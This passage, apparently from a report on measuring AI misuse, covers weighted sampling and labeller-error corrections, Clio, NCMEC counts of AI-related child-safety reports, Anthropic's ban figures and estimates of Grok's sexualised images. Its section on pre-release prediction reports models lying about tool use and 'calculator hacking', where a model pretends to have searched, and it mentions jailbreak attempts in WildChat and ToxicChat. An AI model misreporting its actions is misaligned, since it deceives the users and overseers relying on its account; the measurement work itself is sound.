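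The raw fraction of violations in this sample is 401 in 10,000, or 4%, which is forty times too high. When the system divides by the selection probabilities, the views cancel out and each post counts as 1 divided by its score. That is about 1.01 for a high-scoring post and 100 for a low-scoring one:

(400 × 1.01 + 1 × 100) / (5,000 × 1.01 + 5,000 × 100) ≈ 0.1%

The risk score affects only which posts the language model labels. A post with a score of 0.99 still counts as harmless if the language model judges it harmless. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse at telling violations from other posts. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true share, while the confidence interval became 63% wider. A bad risk score therefore makes Pinterest's estimate less precise, and the wider interval shows this. Google Flu Trends, by contrast, gave wrong estimates when people's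 searches changed, without any sign of greater uncertainty.

The low-scoring violations limit the precision. The sample in the example contained only one, which provides a fifth of the estimate. With none, the estimate would have been 0.08%, and with three, 0.14%. Even so, the typical error is about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for a sample of the same size drawn without using the scores, which would contain about ten violations. In three areas of Pinterest's policy, using the scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

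Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise, though. When the researchers raised the score to the fourth power in their simulation, the confidence interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few posts with very large weights dominated each estimate.

### Labelling errors when violations are rare

The language model cost less than a tenth as much as human review and took about a fifteenth of the time, which made daily measurement practical. Its labels are about as good as a human reviewer's overall, but models differ in which violations they miss. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 percentage points fewer violations than a single human reviewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more. If the human caught 80%, the two models would catch 66% and 84%. Switching from Claude to Gemini would then raise the number of violations found by about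 a quarter, even if users posted the same things.

False positives are usually a bigger problem. If r is the labeller's sensitivity and f is its false positive rate, then:

measured share = r·θ + f·(1 − θ)

The first term is the violations the labeller catches, and the second is the harmless items it wrongly flags. Suppose the true share is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the false positive rate is 0.1%. Out of a million views, 1,000 are of violations, and the labeller catches 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,000. The measured share is therefore 1,899 in a million, or 0.19%, which is almost double the true share. More than half of the flagged views are mistakes.

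Missed violations affect the measured share less than false positives do. If the labeller caught only 50% of violations instead of 90%, the measured share would fall from 0.19% to 0.15%. Pinterest therefore tunes its language model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives.

If r and f are known, solving the equation for θ gives the true share. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

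θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives back 0.1%. But the correction needs a precise estimate of f. If experts check 10,000 harmless items and find ten that the labeller wrongly flagged, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected share could then be from 0.01% to 0.16%. To estimate f to within a tenth of its value, experts would have to check around 380,000 harmless items, so the correction can require more human review than the original estimate would have.

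Labelling errors also make improvements look smaller. If Pinterest halved the true share from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured share would fall from 0.19% to 0.145%, a drop of about a quarter. False positives come from harmless posts, and the number of those would hardly change.

Pinterest reports the uncorrected share unless f reaches about a tenth of that share or labelling errors could be mistaken for a real trend. To estimate r and f, it sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. A hand-picked test set could give misleading values, since the language model may make more mistakes on the popular or risky posts that matter most to the estimate. When the measured share rises suddenly, the team relabels the same posts and has experts check the violations that most affect the estimate before accepting the rise as real.

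### A cheaper proxy calibrated on the labels

Pinterest also runs hundreds of experiments at a time, in which different users see different versions of the service, and labelling a separate sample for every version would cost too much. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe a proxy for this purpose. They sort posts into buckets by model score and use the daily labelled sample to estimate what fraction of views in each bucket goes to a given category of content. They then combine these fractions according to how much each bucket is viewed in an experiment:

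share = Σ_b (bucket b's fraction of views) × (share of the category in bucket b)

For example, if 2% of views are in a bucket where the category's share is 60%, and the other 98% are in one where it is 0.5%, the estimate is 1.2% + 0.49%, or 1.69%. The calculation needs no new labels, but unlike the direct sample, it assumes that a score means the same thing in the experiment as on the rest of the platform.

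In about 300 audits, the proxy's 95% confidence interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time, which is a good result because the direct estimate has its own sampling error. The proxy was less accurate at measuring the effect of two filters that removed high-scoring posts. Direct labelling showed one category falling by 0.70 percentage points and the other by 0.31, while the proxy showed falls of 1.03 and 0.49.

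Xu and colleagues consider these results consistent, and the differences could be due to chance. The differences could also have arisen because Pinterest replaced some of the removed posts with similar ones that had misleadingly low scores. In that case, acting on the score would have made it a worse proxy, even though nobody was trying to evade the filter.

### Clustering private conversations with Clio

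An AI company can sample conversations in much the same way, but conversations with an AI are more private than posts on Pinterest. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff reading the conversations.

Clio first uses a language model to summarise each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, while leaving out private details. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar lists, and a standard algorithm uses the lists to group the summaries into clusters. Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Analysts see the descriptions and totals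 but not the conversations.

To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information remained in the final clusters. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later found in *CLIOPATRA* that a local copy of Clio could leak private details from synthetic chats, although a third-party audit for Anthropic had failed to re-identify any users.

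An accuracy of 94% is good enough for common topics but not for rare ones. If there were 20 categories and the 6% of errors were spread evenly over the 19 wrong ones, each category would wrongly receive about 0.3% of the conversations that belonged elsewhere. A category with a true share of 0.1% would then appear to have about 0.4%.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. It is better at finding misuse that many accounts commit in the same way. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Clio found one large cluster of accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually,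 but investigators found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. A labeller judging a random sample one conversation at a time would have marked these conversations as harmless, however large the sample.

The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's automatic safety classifiers. A version of Claude rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they seemed. Each cluster's average rating had a correlation of 0.71 with the fraction of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. Where the two disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged harmless requests, including help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. Comparing two automatic labellers takes little work and can find errors like these, but it won't reveal errors that both make.

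In spring 2026, according to Anthropic, three outside research institutions ran their own studies through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study used about 250,000 conversations, excluding those from Team, Enterprise and API customers, and Anthropic reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it. An outside team could in principle use the same arrangement to estimate misuse, but the estimate would exclude the same customers.

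### Very small shares at OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI also published estimates of the share of users who showed signs of distress in private traffic. Of weekly users, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. None of this is misuse, but a company that can estimate and publish shares this small could presumably do the same for fraud or malware.

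The shares of messages are even smaller, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania. If a labeller wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, it would report 0.01% even if no messages showed signs of either. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But OpenAI doesn't give the sensitivity or false positive rate behind its estimates, so readers can't apply the Rogan–Gladen correction.

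False positives can also add up over a week. Suppose the labeller wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and one flagged message is enough to count a user. The platform would wrongly count about 0.1% of healthy users who send 100 messages in a week, more than the 0.07% that OpenAI reported. A false positive rate that is negligible for messages can therefore be too high for users, though OpenAI may well check users in a way that avoids this.

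In February, OpenAI (2026) launched OpenAI Signals, which publishes quarterly data on who uses ChatGPT and for what, including the shares of messages about work, writing and technical help. The data do not cover misuse, and they exclude users who have opted out of training.

### Predicting how often a model will misbehave

OpenAI has also tested whether it can predict a new model's rare misbehaviour in ChatGPT before releasing the model. These tests do not cover misuse by users, but they are unusual because the researchers could compare their predictions with real traffic.

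In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about having used a tool. After the release, the same grader labelled the new model's replies to real users. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations. Besides the exclusions mentioned earlier, such as Temporary Chats, business accounts and API traffic, it left out conversations with OpenAI employees and conversations with attached files.

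The predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption is hard to beat when little changes, and Yang and colleagues used a similar comparison for flu. The simulation was more useful for the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. For eight of them, its predictions were closer to the real rates than the assumption of no change.

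The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than to changes in what users asked.

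The same grader labelled both sets of replies, so the comparison is also a limited test of whether the rates are correct. If the grader missed half of all misbehaviour in both sets, both rates would be half their true values, but the predictions would look just as accurate.

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the test with public ones from *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered that collection of about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to the publication of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies with those in real traffic.

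The predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. A prediction of 0.1% would usually mean a real rate between about 0.01% and 1.1%. This is enough to distinguish common problems from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a problem has doubled. The errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour involving tool use or longer tasks, which are largely absent from WildChat. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

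For the models covered by both kinds of test, WildChat gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. The rate of forbidden replies depends both on how often people ask for them and on how often the model refuses, so these results don't show that WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users closely enough to estimate misuse too. If WildChat contained five times as many requests for forbidden sexual content as ChatGPT, but the requests were so blatant that the model was only a fifth as likely to comply, the rate of forbidden replies would be the same in both places.

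### Where the 8% figure comes from

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI monitors can anticipate unethical actions, gives a much higher estimate of misuse, with malicious queries making up roughly 8% of all queries in real-world deployments. It cites WildChat and a smaller dataset, ToxicChat, but doesn't explain how it arrived at 8%.

For ToxicChat, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, collected 10,166 opening messages to an online demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. They found that 7.10% were toxic, and that 1.75% were attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic toxicity detectors on the users' messages:

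| Flagged by | Share of WildChat user messages |
|---|---|
| Detoxify | 8.12% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.05% |
| At least one of them | 10.46% |
| Both | 3.73% |

The Detoxify result is the closest match to 8%, but these shares count toxic messages, not malicious ones. Of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.51% were sexual, so about 0.7% of all user messages were flagged mainly for another reason. Many of the sexual messages would break a provider's rules without being malicious. A polite request for a convincing letter from a bank may come from a fraudster but would not look toxic.

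The share also depends heavily on where the messages come from. The same OpenAI tool flagged 3.08% of user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection from a free research site, but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to share. WildChat's share is almost 40 times ShareGPT's.

A free research demo attracts different people from a commercial service. WildChat's users didn't need an account, so they couldn't lose one for breaking the rules. Some probably came because other services had refused their requests, and others to see what the chatbot would do. If people who write toxic messages are ten times as likely as everyone else to use such a demo, and people in both groups send the same number of messages on average, a toxic share of 0.9% on a commercial service would become about 8% on the demo.

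The agreement to publish the chats has the opposite effect for fraud and other misuse that people want to hide. The demos also date from 2023 and early 2024. A few enthusiasts can greatly affect their totals. One prompt for getting around the rules appeared 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 users. Lin and colleagues warn that busier services such as ChatGPT would better represent the public.

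The assessment of a detector depends heavily on the figure used for the share of queries that are malicious. *PreAct-Bench* gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of malicious queries and wrongly flags 10% of the others. About 44% of its warnings will be correct if 8% of queries are malicious, but fewer than 1% will be correct if only 0.1% of queries are malicious.

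## Counts of child-safety reports and banned accounts as signals of misuse

Outsiders who can't sample an AI company's traffic mostly have to rely on published counts, such as the number of child-safety reports that companies file and the number of accounts they ban. Both have risen steeply since 2023. The increases may mean that misuse is becoming more common, but counts also rise when more people use AI, companies catch more misuse, or companies change what they report.

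### What goes into a count

A count of misuse is the product of four quantities:

count = traffic × misuse share × detection rate × reporting rate

The detection rate is the fraction of misuse that the company notices, and the reporting rate is the fraction of noticed misuse that it reports. Suppose a platform handles 100 million conversations a month and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, are misuse. The company notices 20% of these and reports half of what it notices, so the count of reports is 10,000. A year later, traffic has doubled and the misuse share has halved, so there are still 100,000 misuse conversations. But the company now notices 40% of them and reports all of those, so the count has quadrupled to 40,000 even though the misuse share has fallen.

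Someone who sees only the two counts can't tell which of the four quantities changed. The formula also leaves out harmless items that a company reports by mistake, and these can outnumber the real cases.

A change in the reporting rate can greatly change the number of reports. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, received 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking from online platforms in 2023. The REPORT Act made such reports compulsory in 2024, and platforms filed 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the twelvefold rise to the law and considers the new figure more realistic. Trafficking may also have increased, but these two counts are not enough to determine by how much.

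### AI-related reports in 2025

NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in January 2023. It counted 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the 2025 reports like this:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Submissions by Amazon AI Services, with no information that police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, with no text prompt included | Over 145,000 |
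| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how anyone used it | Over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material by uploading a file and writing a prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data, apart from Amazon's submissions | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |

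Only about 7,000 reports, or one in 200, definitely concerned users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a broader figure of 182,000 for possessing, generating or attempting to generate such material, which matches the sum of three rows in the table. About four-fifths of these are the 145,000 reports without a text prompt. Uploading an abuse image to an AI service is certainly misuse, but without the prompt it is hard to know whether the user wanted a new image.

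None of these figures is a share of AI use. AI-related reports made up about 7% of the 21.3 million reports the CyberTipline received in 2025, or about 2% without Amazon's. Most of the total came from social media and messaging services, so the percentage could fall because Facebook filed more reports, even if AI use didn't change.

More than 2,000 companies had registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 filed a report in 2025. Some of the rest may have had nothing to report, and others may not have looked.

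### One checkbox for different events

Amazon's reports came from scans of its AI training data, not from users' requests to its models. The company compared images and videos it had collected from the public web with a database of known abuse images, removed the matches and reported them.

The reports still counted as AI-related because the CyberTipline's form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, explains that companies ticked it for new AI-generated images, written requests for such images, known images that users uploaded with a prompt, and known images in training data. In NCMEC's technical instructions, the label on a file meant that the content was believed to be AI-generated. Companies could use a text box to explain what had happened, but didn't have to. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues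 had already described this ambiguity in May 2025, after interviewing companies and NCMEC.

In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. The next day, the newspaper added a correction saying that the total also included attempts to create material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction still didn't mention training data. NCMEC called the increase alarming, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading.

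Bloomberg published the explanation in January 2026, in an investigation that also appeared in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the AI-related reports from the first half of 2025 therefore did not involve AI-generated images. Amazon also said it had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches, which produced many false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about the false positives only the week before.

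The reports included far more false positives than the January coverage suggested. Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 reports and confirmed only 4,376 as abuse material. It retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. Nearly all the reported files were neither AI-generated abuse images, as newspaper readers first assumed, nor photographs of real abuse, as they later assumed. Amazon had scanned billions of files, so even a tiny false positive rate produced over a million mistakes.

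The correction may also have led people to underestimate the number of AI-related reports from sources other than Amazon. Fallon McNulty, who heads the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that these had come in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn concluded that there were very few reports of AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn's conclusion is fair if it covers only the 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing such material. But two months later, NCMEC's breakdown listed about 330,000 AI-related reports from sources other than Amazon, and OpenAI alone had filed about 75,000 in the first half of 2025. McNulty may have been referring only to training data.

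NCMEC has since removed Amazon's reports from its page and now gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000". Its count of reports with an unclear link to AI has grown from 133,000 to 200,000. The increase probably accounts for the roughly 70,000 reports missing from the categories in the first breakdown.

The page still lists 67,000 reports for 2024, although Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year. If the 67,000 includes those reports, excluding Amazon from both years gives an elevenfold rise, from about 36,000 to 400,000. The rise is sixfold if Amazon is excluded only from 2025, and 22-fold if it is included in both years.

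Companies also failed to label many AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had labeled slightly over 11,000. Amazon's reports didn't include the files, which is presumably why they aren't counted in the 11,000. Even if the staff agreed with all the companies' labels, the companies had labeled only about 7% of the files the staff identified.

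### Child-safety counts in 2026

OpenAI's reports continued to rise, from 75,027 in the first half of 2025 to 126,597 in the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%. If ChatGPT's traffic grew by more than 69% and OpenAI detected and reported abuse at the same rate, the share of traffic it reported would have fallen. OpenAI may also file several reports about the same user or image, so the number of offenders could have grown by more or less than 69%.

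xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, filed over 135,000 reports in 2025 and had already filed over 127,000 in 2026 by June, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*.

Anthropic's figures have grown fastest, from 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second half and 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. The unit changed from pieces of content to reports, and the company added a classifier that recognises abuse images missing from databases of known images. But the classifier accounts for only 2,018 of the newest reports. Another 12,614 came from matching files with known images, the only method Anthropic mentioned in early 2025, so the classifier can't explain most of the rise. Matching detects copies of known images that users upload, so these reports provide little information about what people use Claude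 to create.

Figures for a single state avoid the problem with Amazon's reports, which contained no locations. *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI*, a press release from a Georgia senator, gives the number of reports of AI-generated abuse material that NCMEC passed to the state's investigators: 14 in 2023, 105 in 2024, 202 in 2025 and 448 in the first quarter of 2026. The release gives the increase as 3,100%, but that compares a full year with three months. The quarterly average in 2023 was 3.5, so the quarterly rate rose 128-fold.

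Some of that rise may come from more complete reports. NCMEC can send a report to Georgia only if the report shows that the user was there. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, more than 90% of xAI's 2025 reports originally had too little user information for police to act on. NCMEC noticed significant improvements in xAI's reports in early 2026. An offence in Atlanta that would once have been counted only in the national total could now also be counted in Georgia's.

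The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds abuse images online and has them removed, counts the images it identifies itself. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. This count avoids the checkbox problem, but it still depends on where the foundation looks and for how long.

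Several organisations using different methods have all found more AI-related abuse, so the total has probably grown. But AI use has grown too, and these counts can't show which has grown faster.

The national total for 2026 will be hard to compare with 2025's. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* describes changes at eight companies after the committee's chairman questioned them. Amazon, for example, now has people check matches before it reports them, which alone would bring the total well below 1.5 million. Even the corrected figures are easy to misread. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) describes an index by the child-safety institute Childlight that shows a rise of more than 8,400% since 2023, but warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge.

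### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous half-year. The company has published these figures since the second half of 2024, when it banned 1.1 million accounts (Anthropic, 2025). Bans then fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
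|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The number of banned accounts may have risen partly because Claude gained users and Anthropic became better at detecting misuse. Anthropic may also have enforced its ban on users in unsupported regions more strictly, which would raise the number without any change in fraud or hacking. Claude's users seem unlikely to have become eight times as prone to misuse within six months.

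The description of the bans has changed too. Through the first half of 2025, it mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy. From the second half, it also listed the consumer and commercial terms and the rules on regions. If Anthropic began to count more kinds of bans then, this could explain some of the rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million. It can't explain the later jump to 11.4 million, because the description was the same in both periods. Anthropic could, however, have begun to enforce some of those rules more strictly.

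Mass account creation could explain the whole increase of about 10 million bans over six months. That is roughly 55,000 a day, which a few groups could plausibly reach by using scripts to open accounts.

Faster detection can have the same effect. Suppose a scammer keeps one account open at a time and replaces it whenever Anthropic bans it. If each account lasts eight days, the scammer goes through about 23 accounts in half a year. If Anthropic instead bans each account after one day, the scammer goes through 181. Bans rise about eightfold, although there is still one scammer with one working account, who probably gets less done because of the interruptions.

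Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of accounts or divide the bans by reason, so the figures can't separate these explanations. Even the total would reveal only the share of accounts that Anthropic banned. If there were 200 million accounts in the first half of 2026, that share would be 5.7%. The share involved in misuse could be higher if Anthropic missed some accounts, or lower if it banned some by mistake.

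Anthropic has published one misuse figure as a share of a total. In its IPO filing, it estimated that customers whose use broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This can't be converted into a share of accounts or messages, because a misused free account brings in no subscription revenue and one large business that breaks a rule can bring in millions of dollars. The figure may also include harmless customers who broke only Anthropic's regional restrictions.

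### Appeals and mistaken bans

Anthropic overturned 10.6% of the bans that people appealed in the first half of 2026. The error rate among all bans may be different, because only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed and they weren't a random sample. Someone banned by mistake has more reason to appeal than someone running a thousand scam accounts, which tends to make the overturn rate higher than the error rate among all bans. But many people with a good case may never appeal, because they don't know how or they switch to another chatbot.

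If every mistaken ban led to a successful appeal, there were 42,000 mistakes, or 0.4% of all bans. If only one in five people with a mistaken ban appealed, and all who appealed won, there were 210,000 mistakes, or 1.8%. If people who didn't appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, there were about 1.2 million mistakes. Anthropic could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed.

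The overturn rate has tripled since the previous half-year, while the number of appeals per ban has hardly changed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The steady appeal rate is slight evidence against the idea that nearly all the extra bans hit disposable accounts, whose owners would have little reason to appeal. The evidence is only slight because someone who can open accounts by script can probably file appeals by script too.

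### The 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

A count divided into categories may seem more useful, because dividing one category by the total cancels out changes in total traffic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the threat posed by the person, how much the AI contributed and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

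This share is of the 832 accounts that Anthropic caught, investigated and selected for the study. It isn't a share of Claude's users, or even of everyone Anthropic banned for hacking, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025 alone, so the 832 are a tiny and unusual group.

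Better detection of higher-risk attackers could produce the whole rise, even if the mix of attackers stayed the same. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 20% of each group, or 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so a third of the accounts it catches are higher-risk. In the second half, it still catches 20% of the low-risk attackers but 51% of the higher-risk ones, or 255 accounts, which raises the higher-risk share to 56%.

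Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also point to changes in what the attackers did. Searching a network for user accounts became more common, while developing malware and phishing became less common. This fits their view that attackers increasingly use AI inside networks they have already broken into. But the evidence comes from the same 832 accounts, so better detection of attackers working inside networks would have produced the same change in techniques.

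The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. More detailed records for the later accounts would probably have raised that number, so better records alone are unlikely to explain the rise in risk. A change in who was caught could still explain it.

They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which doesn't follow from a rising share. If 532 of the accounts came from the first half and 300 from the second, the number with at least medium risk would have fallen from 178 to 168.

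Anthropic has since used the findings to update its classifiers to catch more of the highest-risk users. If the update works, a repeat of the study would probably find an even larger share of high-risk accounts, whether or not attackers had become more dangerous.

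## Grok's sexualised images: estimating a share from public posts

Anthropic's ban counts come without a total number of accounts, but around New Year 2026 outsiders could briefly estimate a share of misuse for Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owned, and anyone could reply to a photo there and ask Grok for an altered version. Because the account posted the results publicly, outsiders could count the images, draw a sample and label it, much as Pinterest does with its own posts.

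On 29 December 2025, X began letting users edit any image on the site with one click. Two days later, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's X account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users were asking Grok to undress women and children in photos.

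### A random sample of 20,000 images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The intervals in this table are calculated from the counts and cover only the chance involved in drawing a sample:

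| Label | Images in sample | Share | Estimated total | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised, adults and children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised, likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

The standard error for a share p in a sample of n images is √(p(1−p)/n). For a share of 0.65 in a sample of 20,000, this is 0.34 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 0.7 points either way. The estimate for children is much less certain in relative terms, because a count of 101 could easily have been 82 or 123 in another sample. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X.

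Labelling errors could affect the estimate more than sampling error. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), the Center used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised and how old the people in it looked. The model had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines the fraction of flagged images that are sexualised with the fraction of sexualised images that the model flags. If both rates were 95%, the errors would cancel out and the share would still be 65%. But if the model flagged every sexualised image and 9.5% of its flags were wrong, F1 would also be 95% and the true share would be 59%. If it made no false flags and missed 9.5% of the sexualised images, F1 would again be 95%, but the true share would be 72%. The range from 59% to 72% is about ten times as wide as the sampling interval. Correcting the share would require knowing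 the two rates separately.

The researchers checked every flagged image of a child by hand. This removes adults the model wrongly labelled as children but doesn't recover children it labelled as adults, so labelling errors probably make the estimate of 23,000 too low. The true number could still be below 23,000, because the sampling interval starts at 19,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) nevertheless gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 and calls the images child sexual abuse material. The Center counted sexualised images, including ones of children in swimwear, and some of these may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

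The estimate also depends on when the posts are collected. Only 29% of the sampled images of children were still publicly available on 15 January, so a sample started that day would have missed most of them.

### Comparing the estimates

Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million images over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They analysed 525,000 images posted from 1 to 7 January. They used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify those as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They applied the resulting share to all 4.4 million images.

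Most of the gap between 41% and 65% arises because the lower figure counts only images of women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the Center's three million images showed women. That is about 43% of all 4.6 million images, close to the 41% figure. The different periods matter little because the Center's two extra days added only about 200,000 images, which could change its share by at most about three points.

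Different definitions could account for the rest. The Center counted images showing a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The newspaper described its own estimate as conservative, and its second model may have let some ordinary swimwear through.

A third sample supports the figure for women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, used a Google model to label 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

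| Analysis | Images posted | Anyone | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 53% | About 43% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 65% | About 43% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Not estimated | At least 41% |

Bouchaud's period includes 31 December and 1 January, when people were making far more images than in the previous week, and most of the sample may come from those two days. Comparing the 53% and 65% figures therefore may not show how the share changed when the surge began.

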